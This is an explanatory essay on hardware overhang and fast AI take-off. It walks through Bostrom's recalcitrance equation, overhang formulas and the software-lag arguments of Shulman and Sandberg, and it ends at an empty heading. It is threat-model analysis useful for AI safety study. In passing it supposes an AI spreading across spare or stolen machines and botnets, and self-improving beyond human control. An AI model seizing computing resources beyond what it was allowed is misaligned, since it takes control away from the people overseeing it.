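# Hardware overhang as a cause of fast AI take-off without feedback loops

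## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a surplus of computing power that already exists when the software for human-level AI first works. Suppose a program has the general abilities of a human adult and runs on one ordinary server. If data centers already hold a million such servers, whoever controls them can copy the program onto all of them and have a million artificial workers, perhaps within days, without inventing anything else or building any new chips.

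The idea is part of a debate about how quickly AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such a surplus could make this transition very fast, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

Compute means computing power. Engineers measure a machine's compute in operations per second and a task's compute in total operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Amounts of compute differ so widely that people often compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a million servers is six orders of magnitude more than one.

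Today's AI uses compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, a computer creates a model by running through an enormous body of text or other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers as it goes. Inference is running the finished model. The operations these stages take are called training compute and inference compute. Training is by far the bigger single job. The online essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) puts the training data of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, at about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A single copy of the finished model, working at 40 tokens per second, would need almost 12,000 years to process that much text.

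Human-level software is a program that matches a typical adult's general problem-solving ability, given enough compute. Such a program could still take a year to answer a question on any machine that exists. Take-off is the passage from human-level AI to AI far more capable than all of humanity. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of her reading guide to Bostrom's book, explains that he classified take-offs by how long they last. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also gives these as Bostrom's categories, though it notes that researchers measure take-off in different ways. Some writers also include the speed-up before human-level AI, but Bostrom's definition and the overhang argument both start at human level.

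In the standard definition, from the research group AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a hardware overhang is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software for them. If the owners of that hardware turn it over to AI, many powerful systems will probably exist as soon as one does.

The same page describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives before the hardware has become cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare. If one copy needs an entire ten-billion-dollar supercomputer, a second copy needs another, and the number of artificial workers can grow only as fast as people can pay for machines and build them.

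Which of the two cases occurs depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that computing power keeps doubling according to Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and denser chips, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. In this scenario, cheap computing power accumulates until the software is finished, and the software can then use all of it.

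### The overhang as a ratio

A simple fraction captures the size of the surplus:

overhang ratio = compute that a developer can obtain at once ÷ compute needed to run one human-level system

Both quantities are in operations per second. In the opening example, the ratio is one million. A ratio near one corresponds to the opposite case, where AI is expensive and rare. If the ratio is below one, the software is finished but no available machine can run it at human speed.

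Counting all the world's chips would overstate the numerator, because most of them belong to others and are already in use. A comment under *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), a short post about the confusion over the term, argues that forecasts should be based on how much hardware a lab could use if it wanted to, not on global supply.

The overhang is also smaller if "at once" means within days than if it means within years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a lab waits for compute at different levels of spending. Below about $30 million, a lab can rent chips with practically no delay. Between $30 million and $1 billion, it has to buy them, which takes around half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. For a take-off that lasts days, the top of the fraction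 includes only the machines that a developer already controls or can rent (or that an AI could steal). For a take-off that lasts a year or two, it can also include purchases and some new buildings.

The denominator, the compute needed to run the system, depends on the software. If programmers find a way to run the same system with a hundredth of the compute, the ratio rises a hundredfold without any change in hardware. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines an overhang entirely in terms of software, as a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

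The 2024 essay on an "extreme" overhang estimates how many copies of a model its training cluster can run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 chips. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can run a model of that size at about 2,000 tokens per second across all copies. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, one chip can run 50 copies, and the whole cluster can run about 1.2 million.

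That figure describes a 2024 language model, which was not human-level. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* assumes that the same proportions will hold for a human-level system, but acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need smaller training clusters and so leave a smaller surplus. The choice of 40 tokens per second matters just as much, because a system that has to generate long chains of reasoning to match one person would need more compute per "worker", and the ratio would fall in proportion.

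### Three uses of the term

People use "overhang" for several different surpluses, often without saying which. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that there is no consensus definition, and that the most common answer among friends its author asked was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post dismisses this definition as useless, which is partly fair. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the statement could hardly be false. Three other uses of the term are worth distinguishing.

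A hardware overhang can mean surplus compute for running finished software. AI Impacts defines the term this way, and this is the sense that bears on Bostrom's question, because the surplus takes effect after human-level AI exists. The way developers now build AI makes some surplus of this kind likely. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that if compute to build AI is scarce, the end of training frees a large stock of hardware to run it. A reader commenting under AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) guesses that OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model on about 10,000 chips, and that the model runs on about 8. The reader adds that the gap widens as models grow, because tripling a model's size triples the compute needed to run it but multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine.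 (Developers usually train a model three times as large on about three times as much data.) Even so, a reply on the AI Impacts blog says that this use of "overhang" had become less common.

*Surplus compute for training larger models.* The spare resource here is largely money. Andy Jones argued this in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. By his estimate, the model had cost about $5 million in compute. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital equipment, so any of them could easily have afforded a project a hundred times larger. Jones also noted that the supply of chips could limit such projects. GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, so a single project a hundred times larger would have taken roughly a full quarter's output, and several at once could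 have exhausted the supply.

*Taboo "compute overhang"* favors a definition along these lines, in which an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly grow. One commenter objected that this has little to do with the take-off question in Bostrom's book. The objection is fair, because spending more on training produces a new, better model after months of work and can happen long before AI reaches human level. Using spare compute for inference instead provides more or faster copies of a finished model.

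A hardware overhang can mean surplus compute that builds up during a pause. If a law caps the size of training runs while chip factories carry on as before, labs could train much larger models when the cap ends than they could under it. AI Impacts suggests measuring this overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which installed compute doubles every six months whether or not research continues, so it grows sixteenfold in two years. People disagree about how much of the lost progress labs would recover after a pause.

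"Capability overhang" and "product overhang" refer instead to abilities that existing models have but people do not yet use. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny of Anthropic uses "product overhang" for things a model can do that no product yet lets it do.

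### A one-off gain and a feedback loop

Most accounts of a very fast take-off rely on a feedback loop, also called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. A hardware overhang, by contrast, is a stock of unused computing power that runs out once it is all in use. Muehlhauser and Bostrom list the two as separate reasons why the change from human to machine control might be sudden.

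Two made-up series of numbers show the difference. Each gives the capability of the best AI in arbitrary units.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Feedback loop | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |

In the top row, which shows an overhang, capability doubles every year. In year 3 developers also put a tenfold surplus to use, so capability jumps from 4 to 80 instead of 8. It then goes back to doubling each year, but stays ten times above the old trend. In the bottom row, which shows feedback, the growth factor itself rises each year, from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on. The overhang series is more than three times as high in year 3, but by year 5 the feedback series is more than twice as high, and the gap keeps widening.

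Yearly figures don't show how long the jump takes. Copying a finished program onto machines that are already running might take hours, so an overhang could in principle produce a fast take-off without feedback. But the jump has to cover the whole distance from human level to far beyond humanity, because any progress still needed after it would come at the ordinary pace. The top row also generously assumes that ten times the compute gives ten times the capability.

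Gan's model illustrates the other pattern, a feedback loop. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During that period, the AI's growing skill makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the capability scale and about 3 on the second. Growth in compute accounts for part of the acceleration. If the feedback is removed from Gan's equations and the total is held at 18 months, the halves take roughly 11 and 7 months. These numbers are inputs to a scenario, not forecasts, but the shape is typical of a loop in that most of the progress comes at the end, whereas with an overhang it comes at the start.

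*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) similarly separates three routes to a take-off too quick for people to keep up with. AI might already have abundant hardware available, rapidly develop faster hardware, or rapidly develop smarter software. Only the first route doesn't require AI that makes better AI. In a comment on her guide, Grace calls overhangs "one-off events" and concludes that an argument for sustained rapid growth needs some other basis.

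In practice, the same servers can support both processes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats physical compute as a limit on which capabilities developers can deploy, distinct from the strength of the feedback. It also allows that compute can strengthen the feedback, for instance by shortening each round of development. The difference therefore depends on what work the copies do. A million copies that draft contracts and design bridges produce a one-off gain, however large, but a feedback loop begins if their owner sets them to work on the next AI model.

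## How does Bostrom's 2014 argument work?

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks how long a machine would take to become radically superintelligent once it matched a human adult in general reasoning. He separates this from the question of how far off human-level AI is. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the step from there to radical superintelligence to take a week.

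Bostrom measures an AI system's progress against fixed levels of capability. The human baseline is what a typical adult could do in 2014 with the information sources and technology then available in developed countries. The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity in 2014. Take-off is complete when the system reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the civilization baseline. Before then, the system may pass the crossover, the point after which its improvement comes mainly from its own work.

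Bostrom admits that history offers no precedent for a change of this size within hours or even years. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He instead bases his case for a quick take-off on an analysis of what makes a machine easy or hard to improve.

### Effort divided by difficulty

The analysis starts from one equation:

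rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort a given gain in intelligence requires.

Suppose ten engineers raise a system's capability by one point a month. To reach a hundred points a month, their company could hire 990 more engineers of the same quality, if they didn't get in each other's way. Or the original ten could find a kind of improvement that is a hundred times easier to make. Effort would then stay constant while recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, fell by a factor of a hundred. Growth would be just as fast as with a thousand engineers, without any contribution from the AI itself. A hardware overhang similarly lowers recalcitrance, because buying another computer is much easier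 than inventing a better algorithm.

Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its terms. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book, Benthall (2017) also objects that the equation has no units, though he finds it useful for spelling out intuitions. No observation could contradict the equation, because it defines recalcitrance in terms of effort and the resulting improvement. The argument's evidence therefore has to come entirely from what Bostrom says about recalcitrance near the human level.

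Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health have already delivered most of their gains in all but the poorest countries. Enormous effort goes into making organizations work better, but humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

People can improve a machine's algorithms, its content (what it knows) and its hardware. Bostrom finds it difficult to predict how hard it would be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI. This uncertainty makes hardware important in the chapter, because even if nobody can improve the algorithms, the system as a whole may still be easy to improve. Adding computers requires no new understanding of intelligence.

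### Buying, bidding and building

Bostrom thinks extra compute might improve the quality of a system's thinking as well as increase the number and speed of its copies, but he calls the case for quality less straightforward. For number and speed, he writes, the only difficulty is getting access to the computing power. How hard that is depends on how long the developer can wait.

At first, compute grows roughly in line with spending, so twice the money runs about twice as many copies of the AI. Cloud services let a project expand without waiting for deliveries, although a project worried about secrecy might prefer its own machines. Bostrom also mentions botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

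Buying hardware eventually raises its price. Suppose the hardware for one copy of the software rents for $1 an hour and the copy does work worth $40 an hour. Everyone who has the software will want to rent more hardware, and they will bid up the rent until it is close to what one more copy can earn. Bostrom adds that a project with no rivals could pay less, since nobody else would have such a profitable use for the machines. The surplus hardware is therefore cheapest for a developer with a head start and gets more expensive as the software spreads.

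Over a longer period, high demand leads chip factories to produce more and companies to build new factories. Chips also improve, and Bostrom cites the version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about five years, far too long to contribute to a take-off that lasts days.

Bostrom also expects a one-off gain from customized chips. His endnotes cite a suggestion that configurable chips could speed up neural network simulations by up to a hundred times, and a study in which custom processors made climate modeling 24 to 34 times cheaper. Both comparisons are with general-purpose processors, but AI developers now mostly use chips designed with AI in mind, so the first human-level system would probably have much of this gain already.

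| Source of extra compute | Bostrom's estimate of the gain | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting existing machines | Possibly several orders of magnitude | In the short term |
| Customized chips | One or two orders of magnitude, once | Over a somewhat longer period |
| New factories and better chips | No total given | Normally after several years |

Only the top row is a hardware overhang in the strict sense, since the other two require hardware that nobody has made yet. The size of the overhang depends on how "hardware-frugal," in Bostrom's term, the project was before it expanded. He writes that a system that first runs on a PC could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. If prices held, a billion dollars would buy millions of copies. If the first system instead needed a $500 million supercomputer, a billion dollars would buy only enough hardware for two more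 copies, even if the software were equally intelligent.

### Surpluses of knowledge and ideas

Bostrom also uses "overhang" for two other resources that could already be available when human-level AI arrives. One is a content overhang, a stock of existing material, such as the internet, that a system can absorb only after it reaches a certain level of ability. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of TextRunner, a research program that processed 500 million web pages. The AI thinks much faster than an adult but knows much less, so its overall ability is about the same as an adult's. Within weeks it has read the whole Library of Congress and knows far more than any human.

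Language models have since developed in a different order. Their developers train them on trillions of words from the start, so they have already read much of the internet before anyone would call them human-level. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also objects that humanity as a whole already has the contents of the Library of Congress, which have improved its abilities only to a limited extent. This is a good reason to doubt that reading alone leads to strong superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's more modest conclusion that the well-read AI would be at least weakly superintelligent, because no individual person has read the whole library.

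An algorithm overhang is a stock of improvements that people have already designed but a system can't yet use. Bostrom considers it less likely, but gives a possible example in an endnote. When researchers first invented neural networks, running them well took too much computation, so the field shelved them until fast graphics chips made them practical. In this example the ideas came before the hardware needed to run them, which is the reverse of a hardware overhang.

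A surplus of hardware can also mean that software has room for easy improvements. Bostrom discusses whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in detail and running a model of it on a computer. If compute is plentiful and scanning is the last obstacle, the developers may have had little reason to make their program efficient. Once it works, they could find easy ways to reduce the compute it needs, which would let the same machines run more copies. Bostrom expects these easy gains to last only until the most obvious inefficiencies are gone, after which recalcitrance may rise again.

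He also describes ways that progress in algorithms could look sudden. For example, if human-level AI is late because programmers lack one "key insight", finding it might take a system straight from below human level to far above it. This argument is about algorithms, but a long wait for the insight would also give a hardware overhang time to build up.

Another case is an AI with two subsystems, one with specialized techniques for particular problems and one that reasons generally. The AI uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialized subsystem always scores 50, while the general subsystem's score starts at 10 and doubles every month.

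| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized part | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| General part | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Whole system | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 160 |

The system seems stuck for two months, then suddenly starts improving as fast as its general part, although nobody has increased the effort. This would also happen on fixed hardware.

Bostrom borrows a related point from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, a "village idiot" and Einstein are close together, even though people see a vast distance between them. An AI might therefore look stupid for years and then pass through the whole human range in a month or so.

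*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on a forum for effective altruists, calls these arguments circular. The table shows why this is a fair criticism of the two-subsystem argument. The system doubles monthly after month 3 only because the general part was doubling monthly all along. If that part had taken ten years to double, the system's progress would have been just as slow. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace similarly objects that the two-subsystem and village-idiot examples show how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but give no reason to expect it to be low. She thinks that only the key insight would actually lower it, and that large projects rarely depend on one late discovery.

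The essay adds that we can't infer how long it takes to cross a distance on the intelligence scale from the fact that the distance is short. A reader replied that any sensible measure of the distance should correlate at least somewhat with the time. That seems right, but we can't use a loose correlation to determine whether the crossing would take weeks or decades.

The hardware argument is less open to the charge of circularity because it starts from the fact that people can already buy computers and copy software onto them quickly. But it assumes that plenty of unused compute exists when the software is finished.

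### Where the overhang meets self-improvement

In an article published the same year in the philosophy journal *Think*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat the overhang and self-improvement separately. With an overhang, AIs spread across the existing hardware until they outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a human. Self-improvement begins when an AI as good as its makers at designing AI starts a cascade of further improvements.

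A hardware overhang and self-improvement could each occur without the other. Copies of an AI could run on a million idle servers even if it could do every job except AI research. An AI could also rewrite its own code even if only one supercomputer could run it.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom writes total optimization power as the sum of what the system, the project's staff and the rest of the world each contribute to improving the system. The system reaches what he calls the crossover when it contributes more than the other two combined.

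Grace uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose its search engine becomes 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives barely sooner.

A hardware overhang could immediately make an AI the main contributor to its own improvement. Suppose everyone else's work on the AI equals that of 5,000 engineers, and one copy of the AI does the work of one engineer. A single copy adds little, but 10,000 copies contribute twice as much as everyone else, provided their owner assigns them to improving the AI and their total output grows in proportion to their number. In this case the overhang starts the feedback loop rather than replacing it.

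Bostrom expects human effort to rise even before the crossover, as researchers and investors notice a promising system. But more effort may not bring proportionally faster progress. As a first check, Grace compared government funding for renewable energy, which jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, with several measures of progress in the technology, and found surprisingly little relationship. Spending money on existing computers has a much more predictable result, which is a point in favor of the hardware argument.

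After the crossover, an unused overhang makes the loop run faster. In the simplest version, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance has a constant value *k* and that the AI's optimization power equals its intelligence *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*

The solution is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69 × *k*. If *k* is ten months, the AI's capability doubles about every seven months. If spare hardware makes improvement a hundred times easier, the doubling time falls to about two days. Bostrom says the doubling time might be only seconds if the AI grows through better algorithms or by using an overhang of content or hardware. Growth that requires building computers or factories would take longer.

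The equation doesn't account for the surplus running out. If an AI can double its capability only by taking over twice as many machines, a thousandfold surplus allows about ten doublings. At two days per doubling, the surplus would run out in about three weeks. Further growth would then depend on better software or new hardware, and *k* would rise again.

Bostrom also gives a more explosive model. Before the AI contributes much, constant outside effort *c* doubles its capability every 18 months. Exponential growth from constant effort implies that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so he sets it to 1/*I*. Once the AI's own effort is added, the equation becomes:

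d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The crossover is at *I* = *c*. From there, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinite capability. Bostrom presents this as an illustration and expects physical limits to take effect before then.

Thorstad disputes the argument's starting point. Hardware did improve exponentially, but he argues that this took increasing effort, citing economic models in which the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold over about fifty years. In an endnote to his book, Bostrom concedes that investment and staff grew, but argues that an 18-month doubling per unit of effort becomes more plausible once software advances are included. Thorstad also denies that intelligence doubles whenever hardware does, an objection the endnote doesn't address.

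Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a different problem with growth toward infinity. Self-improvement happens in rounds, since an AI has to design, build and test its successor before the successor can start on the next one. If each round takes some minimum time, only a limited number fit before any given date, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds would have to shrink rapidly toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential if they don't. An overhang might shorten a round by removing the wait for new machines, but designing and testing would still take time.

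Both objections concern the phase after the crossover. They don't affect the hardware argument, because copying a finished program onto spare machines doesn't depend on how research effort turns into better designs.

### From a large surplus to superintelligence

Bostrom states his own doubts on page 77, at the end of the chapter. When he was writing, a small project could easily get much more compute by spending a thousand times as much or by waiting a few years for prices to fall. But the first human-level AI might come from a large project that already uses expensive supercomputers, and Moore's law might have ended by then. He doesn't rule out a slow take-off, but he still considers a fast or moderate one more likely.

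Those doubts weaken the hardware part of his case most. A project that already uses a large share of the world's best computers can't multiply its compute a thousandfold by buying more. If chips have also stopped getting cheaper, waiting won't help much either. Grace and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* go further and argue that developers would probably have put cheap hardware to use before reaching human level.

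Benthall's main objection refutes less of the argument. He shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a self-improving AI's intelligence grows steadily instead of explosively. He wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance; Bostrom discusses diminishing returns several times. More importantly, Benthall's limit on how fast an AI can think assumes that it can't get more hardware. He concludes that an AI trying to improve its predictions would first need faster hardware and better data, but an overhang would supply the hardware.

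Thorstad argues against the hardware argument by pointing out that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is strong evidence against treating compute and intelligence as the same quantity. It is weaker evidence about what extra copies of a program could do, because the software running on those chips was far below human level in general ability. If software can do a person's job, a second machine running it can do a second person's job, even if neither copy is cleverer than the original.

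But a large number of human-level workers is not yet strong superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't calculate in the chapter how many would be enough. His own magnitudes allow a rough calculation. If "several" orders of magnitude means three to five, and custom chips add one or two, a single copy becomes between ten thousand and ten million copies. The world had about seven billion people in 2014. By headcount, even ten million copies are several hundred times too few to reach the civilization baseline, let alone go vastly beyond it. Running the copies faster doesn't make up the difference, because a copy that thinks ten times as fast uses about ten times the compute.

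Ten million tireless and cooperative experts might accomplish more than their number suggests, because most people don't work on difficult intellectual problems and humanity coordinates badly. Bostrom notes that copies also need to coordinate to get the full benefit of their numbers. The article in *Think* avoids the shortfall by assuming a much larger hardware surplus. For AIs to outnumber people, the overhang ratio has to exceed seven billion.

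In Grace's ten-step outline of the chapter, low recalcitrance and growing effort bring a human-level system to the crossover within minutes to years, and self-improvement then takes it to superintelligence. She supplied some of the steps because the chapter doesn't state them. The one she considers most controversial is that rapid progress before the crossover will either become explosive or turn out to have only a short way to go.

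On this reading, the hardware overhang mainly starts the process, and feedback produces most of the gain in capability. Bostrom still treats surplus compute as a danger. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), his recent work lists it among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. But his 2014 figures support a sudden jump from one artificial worker to thousands or millions. Spare hardware could take AI all the way to strong superintelligence without feedback only if the surplus were much larger than those figures, or if extra compute made each copy much more intelligent.

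## When would the overhang be large?

The size of the surplus depends mainly on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle to human-level AI. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences of each case in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). ("Singularity" is a name for the rapid change some people expect once AI overtakes humans.) Sandberg summarized their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

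If hardware is the last obstacle, researchers already know what program to write and are waiting for a computer that can run it. They will probably succeed as soon as the largest machine they can afford is just big enough, so they will have little compute left for a second copy. Sandberg compares this machine to a future version of Sequoia, a US government supercomputer, or of Google's servers.

If software is the last obstacle, cheap compute accumulates while researchers look for the missing ideas, as in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's scenario. Once a program works, its owners can immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones. Salamon (2011) made the same argument about speed, and wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

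Shulman and Sandberg therefore expect the transition to be gradual if human-level AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. A gradual transition would at first go no faster than Moore's law. Sandberg considers a sharp transition more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared for it, and developers would have little time to make the AI safe and a strong incentive to cut corners to be first.

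### The older hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg were responding to a more optimistic argument, which they found in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. Its first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power exceeding a human brain's will be cheap within several decades. The second is that programmers will probably develop human-level software within two decades after that. It follows that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

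In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec predicted that affordable machines would match the brain's abilities by the 2020s. He thought the best supercomputers of 1998 were already almost powerful enough. But he saw no reason for anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so he thought AI research would have to wait for lower prices.

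Bostrom made a similar forecast in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower of his two estimates of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008, and guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough to copy the brain's basic principles. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed the lower estimate by 2005, but in 2008 Bostrom added a note that AI research had apparently produced no major breakthrough.

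Shulman and Sandberg doubted the second premise for this kind of reason. They found that better hardware had brought real gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that in many areas of AI the link was weak and better software often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

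These comparisons overstate how much hardware AI researchers actually used. According to Moravec, quoted in Bostrom's 1998 paper, researchers worked on $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the 1990s they did much of their work on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Funding fell about as fast as computers improved, so for several decades AI programs ran on machines that performed only about a million instructions per second. Researchers had therefore hardly tested what a billionfold increase would do. Developers have since made large gains by training bigger neural networks on more compute, so hardware turned out to matter more than the evidence of 2010 suggested.

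Shulman and Sandberg also attributed slow software progress to what they called serial bottlenecks. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before designing the next. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't replace a thousand people working for ten. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes such limits seriously but suggests that a lack of research inputs has usually been the bigger bottleneck. If that is right, a rush of money and talent into AI would shorten the wait for software and leave less time for a hardware surplus to build up.

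All of this makes a long wait for software look less likely than it did in 2010, but it doesn't refute the claim that such a wait would produce a large hardware surplus.

### A formula for the surplus

The argument fits into a short formula:

overhang = 2^(*T*/*d*) × *s*

*T* is the number of years by which software lags behind sufficient hardware, *d* is the doubling time of compute per dollar, and *s* is the factor by which the developer can raise its spending at once.

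For example, suppose that in 2030 a lab's budget is just enough for one machine that can run human-level AI, but nobody finishes the software until 2040. Compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so it doubles four times in those ten years, and the same budget then covers 16 such machines. If the lab can also raise 100 times as much money as soon as the software works, it can run 16 × 100 = 1,600 copies.

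| Case | *T* (years) | *d* (years) | *s* | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10 | 2.5 | 100 | 1,600 |
| No software lag | 0 | 2.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Longer lag | 20 | 2.5 | 100 | 25,600 |
| Faster hardware progress | 10 | 1.5 | 100 | about 10,200 |
| Slower hardware progress | 10 | 5 | 100 | 400 |
| No extra money | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 16 |
| Much more money | 10 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 16,000 |

The size of the overhang depends heavily on the doubling time because it is in the exponent. Bostrom used 12 and 18 months in 1998. The example uses 2.5 years, which Epoch AI researchers found in 2022 for graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. Progress could slow further. Leiserson and colleagues (2020) explain that chipmakers are running out of room to shrink transistors, but they still see potential gains from better chip designs and more efficient software.

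A slowdown in hardware progress would weaken the link between a late arrival and a sharp transition. If the doubling time stays at 2.5 years, hardware becomes 256 times cheaper over a 20-year lag. If the doubling time rises to ten years halfway through, hardware becomes only 32 times cheaper, because the second decade brings just one more doubling.

The spending factor depends on how much the first system costs, as in Bostrom's comparison of a PC with a $500 million supercomputer. In 1997 the fastest supercomputer could perform 1.5 trillion operations per second, and the US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. Bostrom concluded that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in the short term. For a project that already had the fastest machine, *s* was therefore not much more than two.

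But a project that starts on a PC has a large *s*, so an early arrival could be sharp too. If someone wrote human-level software for a cheap computer as soon as such computers were powerful enough, *T* would be zero, but the overhang could still be in the thousands. Shulman and Sandberg exclude this case by assuming that the first successful project spends nearly all it can afford. This is reasonable if hardware is the last obstacle, because the best-funded projects would get past it first.

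The lag is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate, partly because nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs. In 1998, Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times his low one. That difference is about ten doublings, or 25 years of hardware progress at the current pace. Two people could agree that the software will be ready in 2050 and still disagree by 25 years about how long sufficient hardware will have existed by then.

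For the same reason, a late date doesn't guarantee a long lag. Sandberg writes that it seems hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. His claim follows if cheap human-level hardware arrives by about 2040, as in his version of the older argument. But human-level AI might need far more compute than expected, or chips might stop improving. Hardware could then be the last obstacle even in 2080, and the transition would be both late and smooth.

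The formula also gives the software lag needed for AIs to outnumber people, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine. With a doubling time of 2.5 years and a hundredfold rise in spending, running seven billion copies would require a lag of about 65 years. With the 18-month doubling time that Bostrom used, the lag would be 39 years. Both figures assume that enough chips are for sale when the software is ready, which is doubtful for an order of that size.

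### Brain emulation

Whole brain emulation complicates the choice between hardware and software because it also requires scanning. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model and simulating the model on a computer. The second step depends on neuroscience because modelers have to know which details of a brain cell they can leave out.

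If computing power is the last requirement for brain emulation to be met, researchers could emulate an insect brain first, then a mouse brain, and move on to larger brains as computers improved. The first human emulation might run slower than a real brain, and it would need one of the largest computers in the world, so few people could afford to run a second copy.

If scanning comes last, the computers available when someone first gets a usable scan might be able to run thousands of emulations, and one scan is enough for all of them. Bostrom expects progress to get easier after the first human emulation, according to Grace's summary of his book (p. 68). Until then, the work depends on expensive equipment for scanning brains and interpreting the images. Afterwards, developers can make most improvements by editing software, and they can try new ways of organizing the copies. Restrictive regulation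 could still slow progress.

Neuroscience could also come last. Researchers might have detailed scans and powerful computers but not know how to turn the scans into a working model. Sandberg acknowledged that emulation would then have the same hardware overhang as late AI. He still saw emulation as a possible way to avoid a sharp transition, because people could speed up scanning and neuroscience right away. If both were ready early, compute would be the last obstacle and the overhang would be small.

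In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which Grace summarizes in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers whether emulations would lead to a slower take-off than other AI, and finds it uncertain. The take-off might be slower because emulations would use compute less efficiently, which would leave a smaller overhang. Grace is also unsure that it would be slower, and thinks there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

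### One missing discovery

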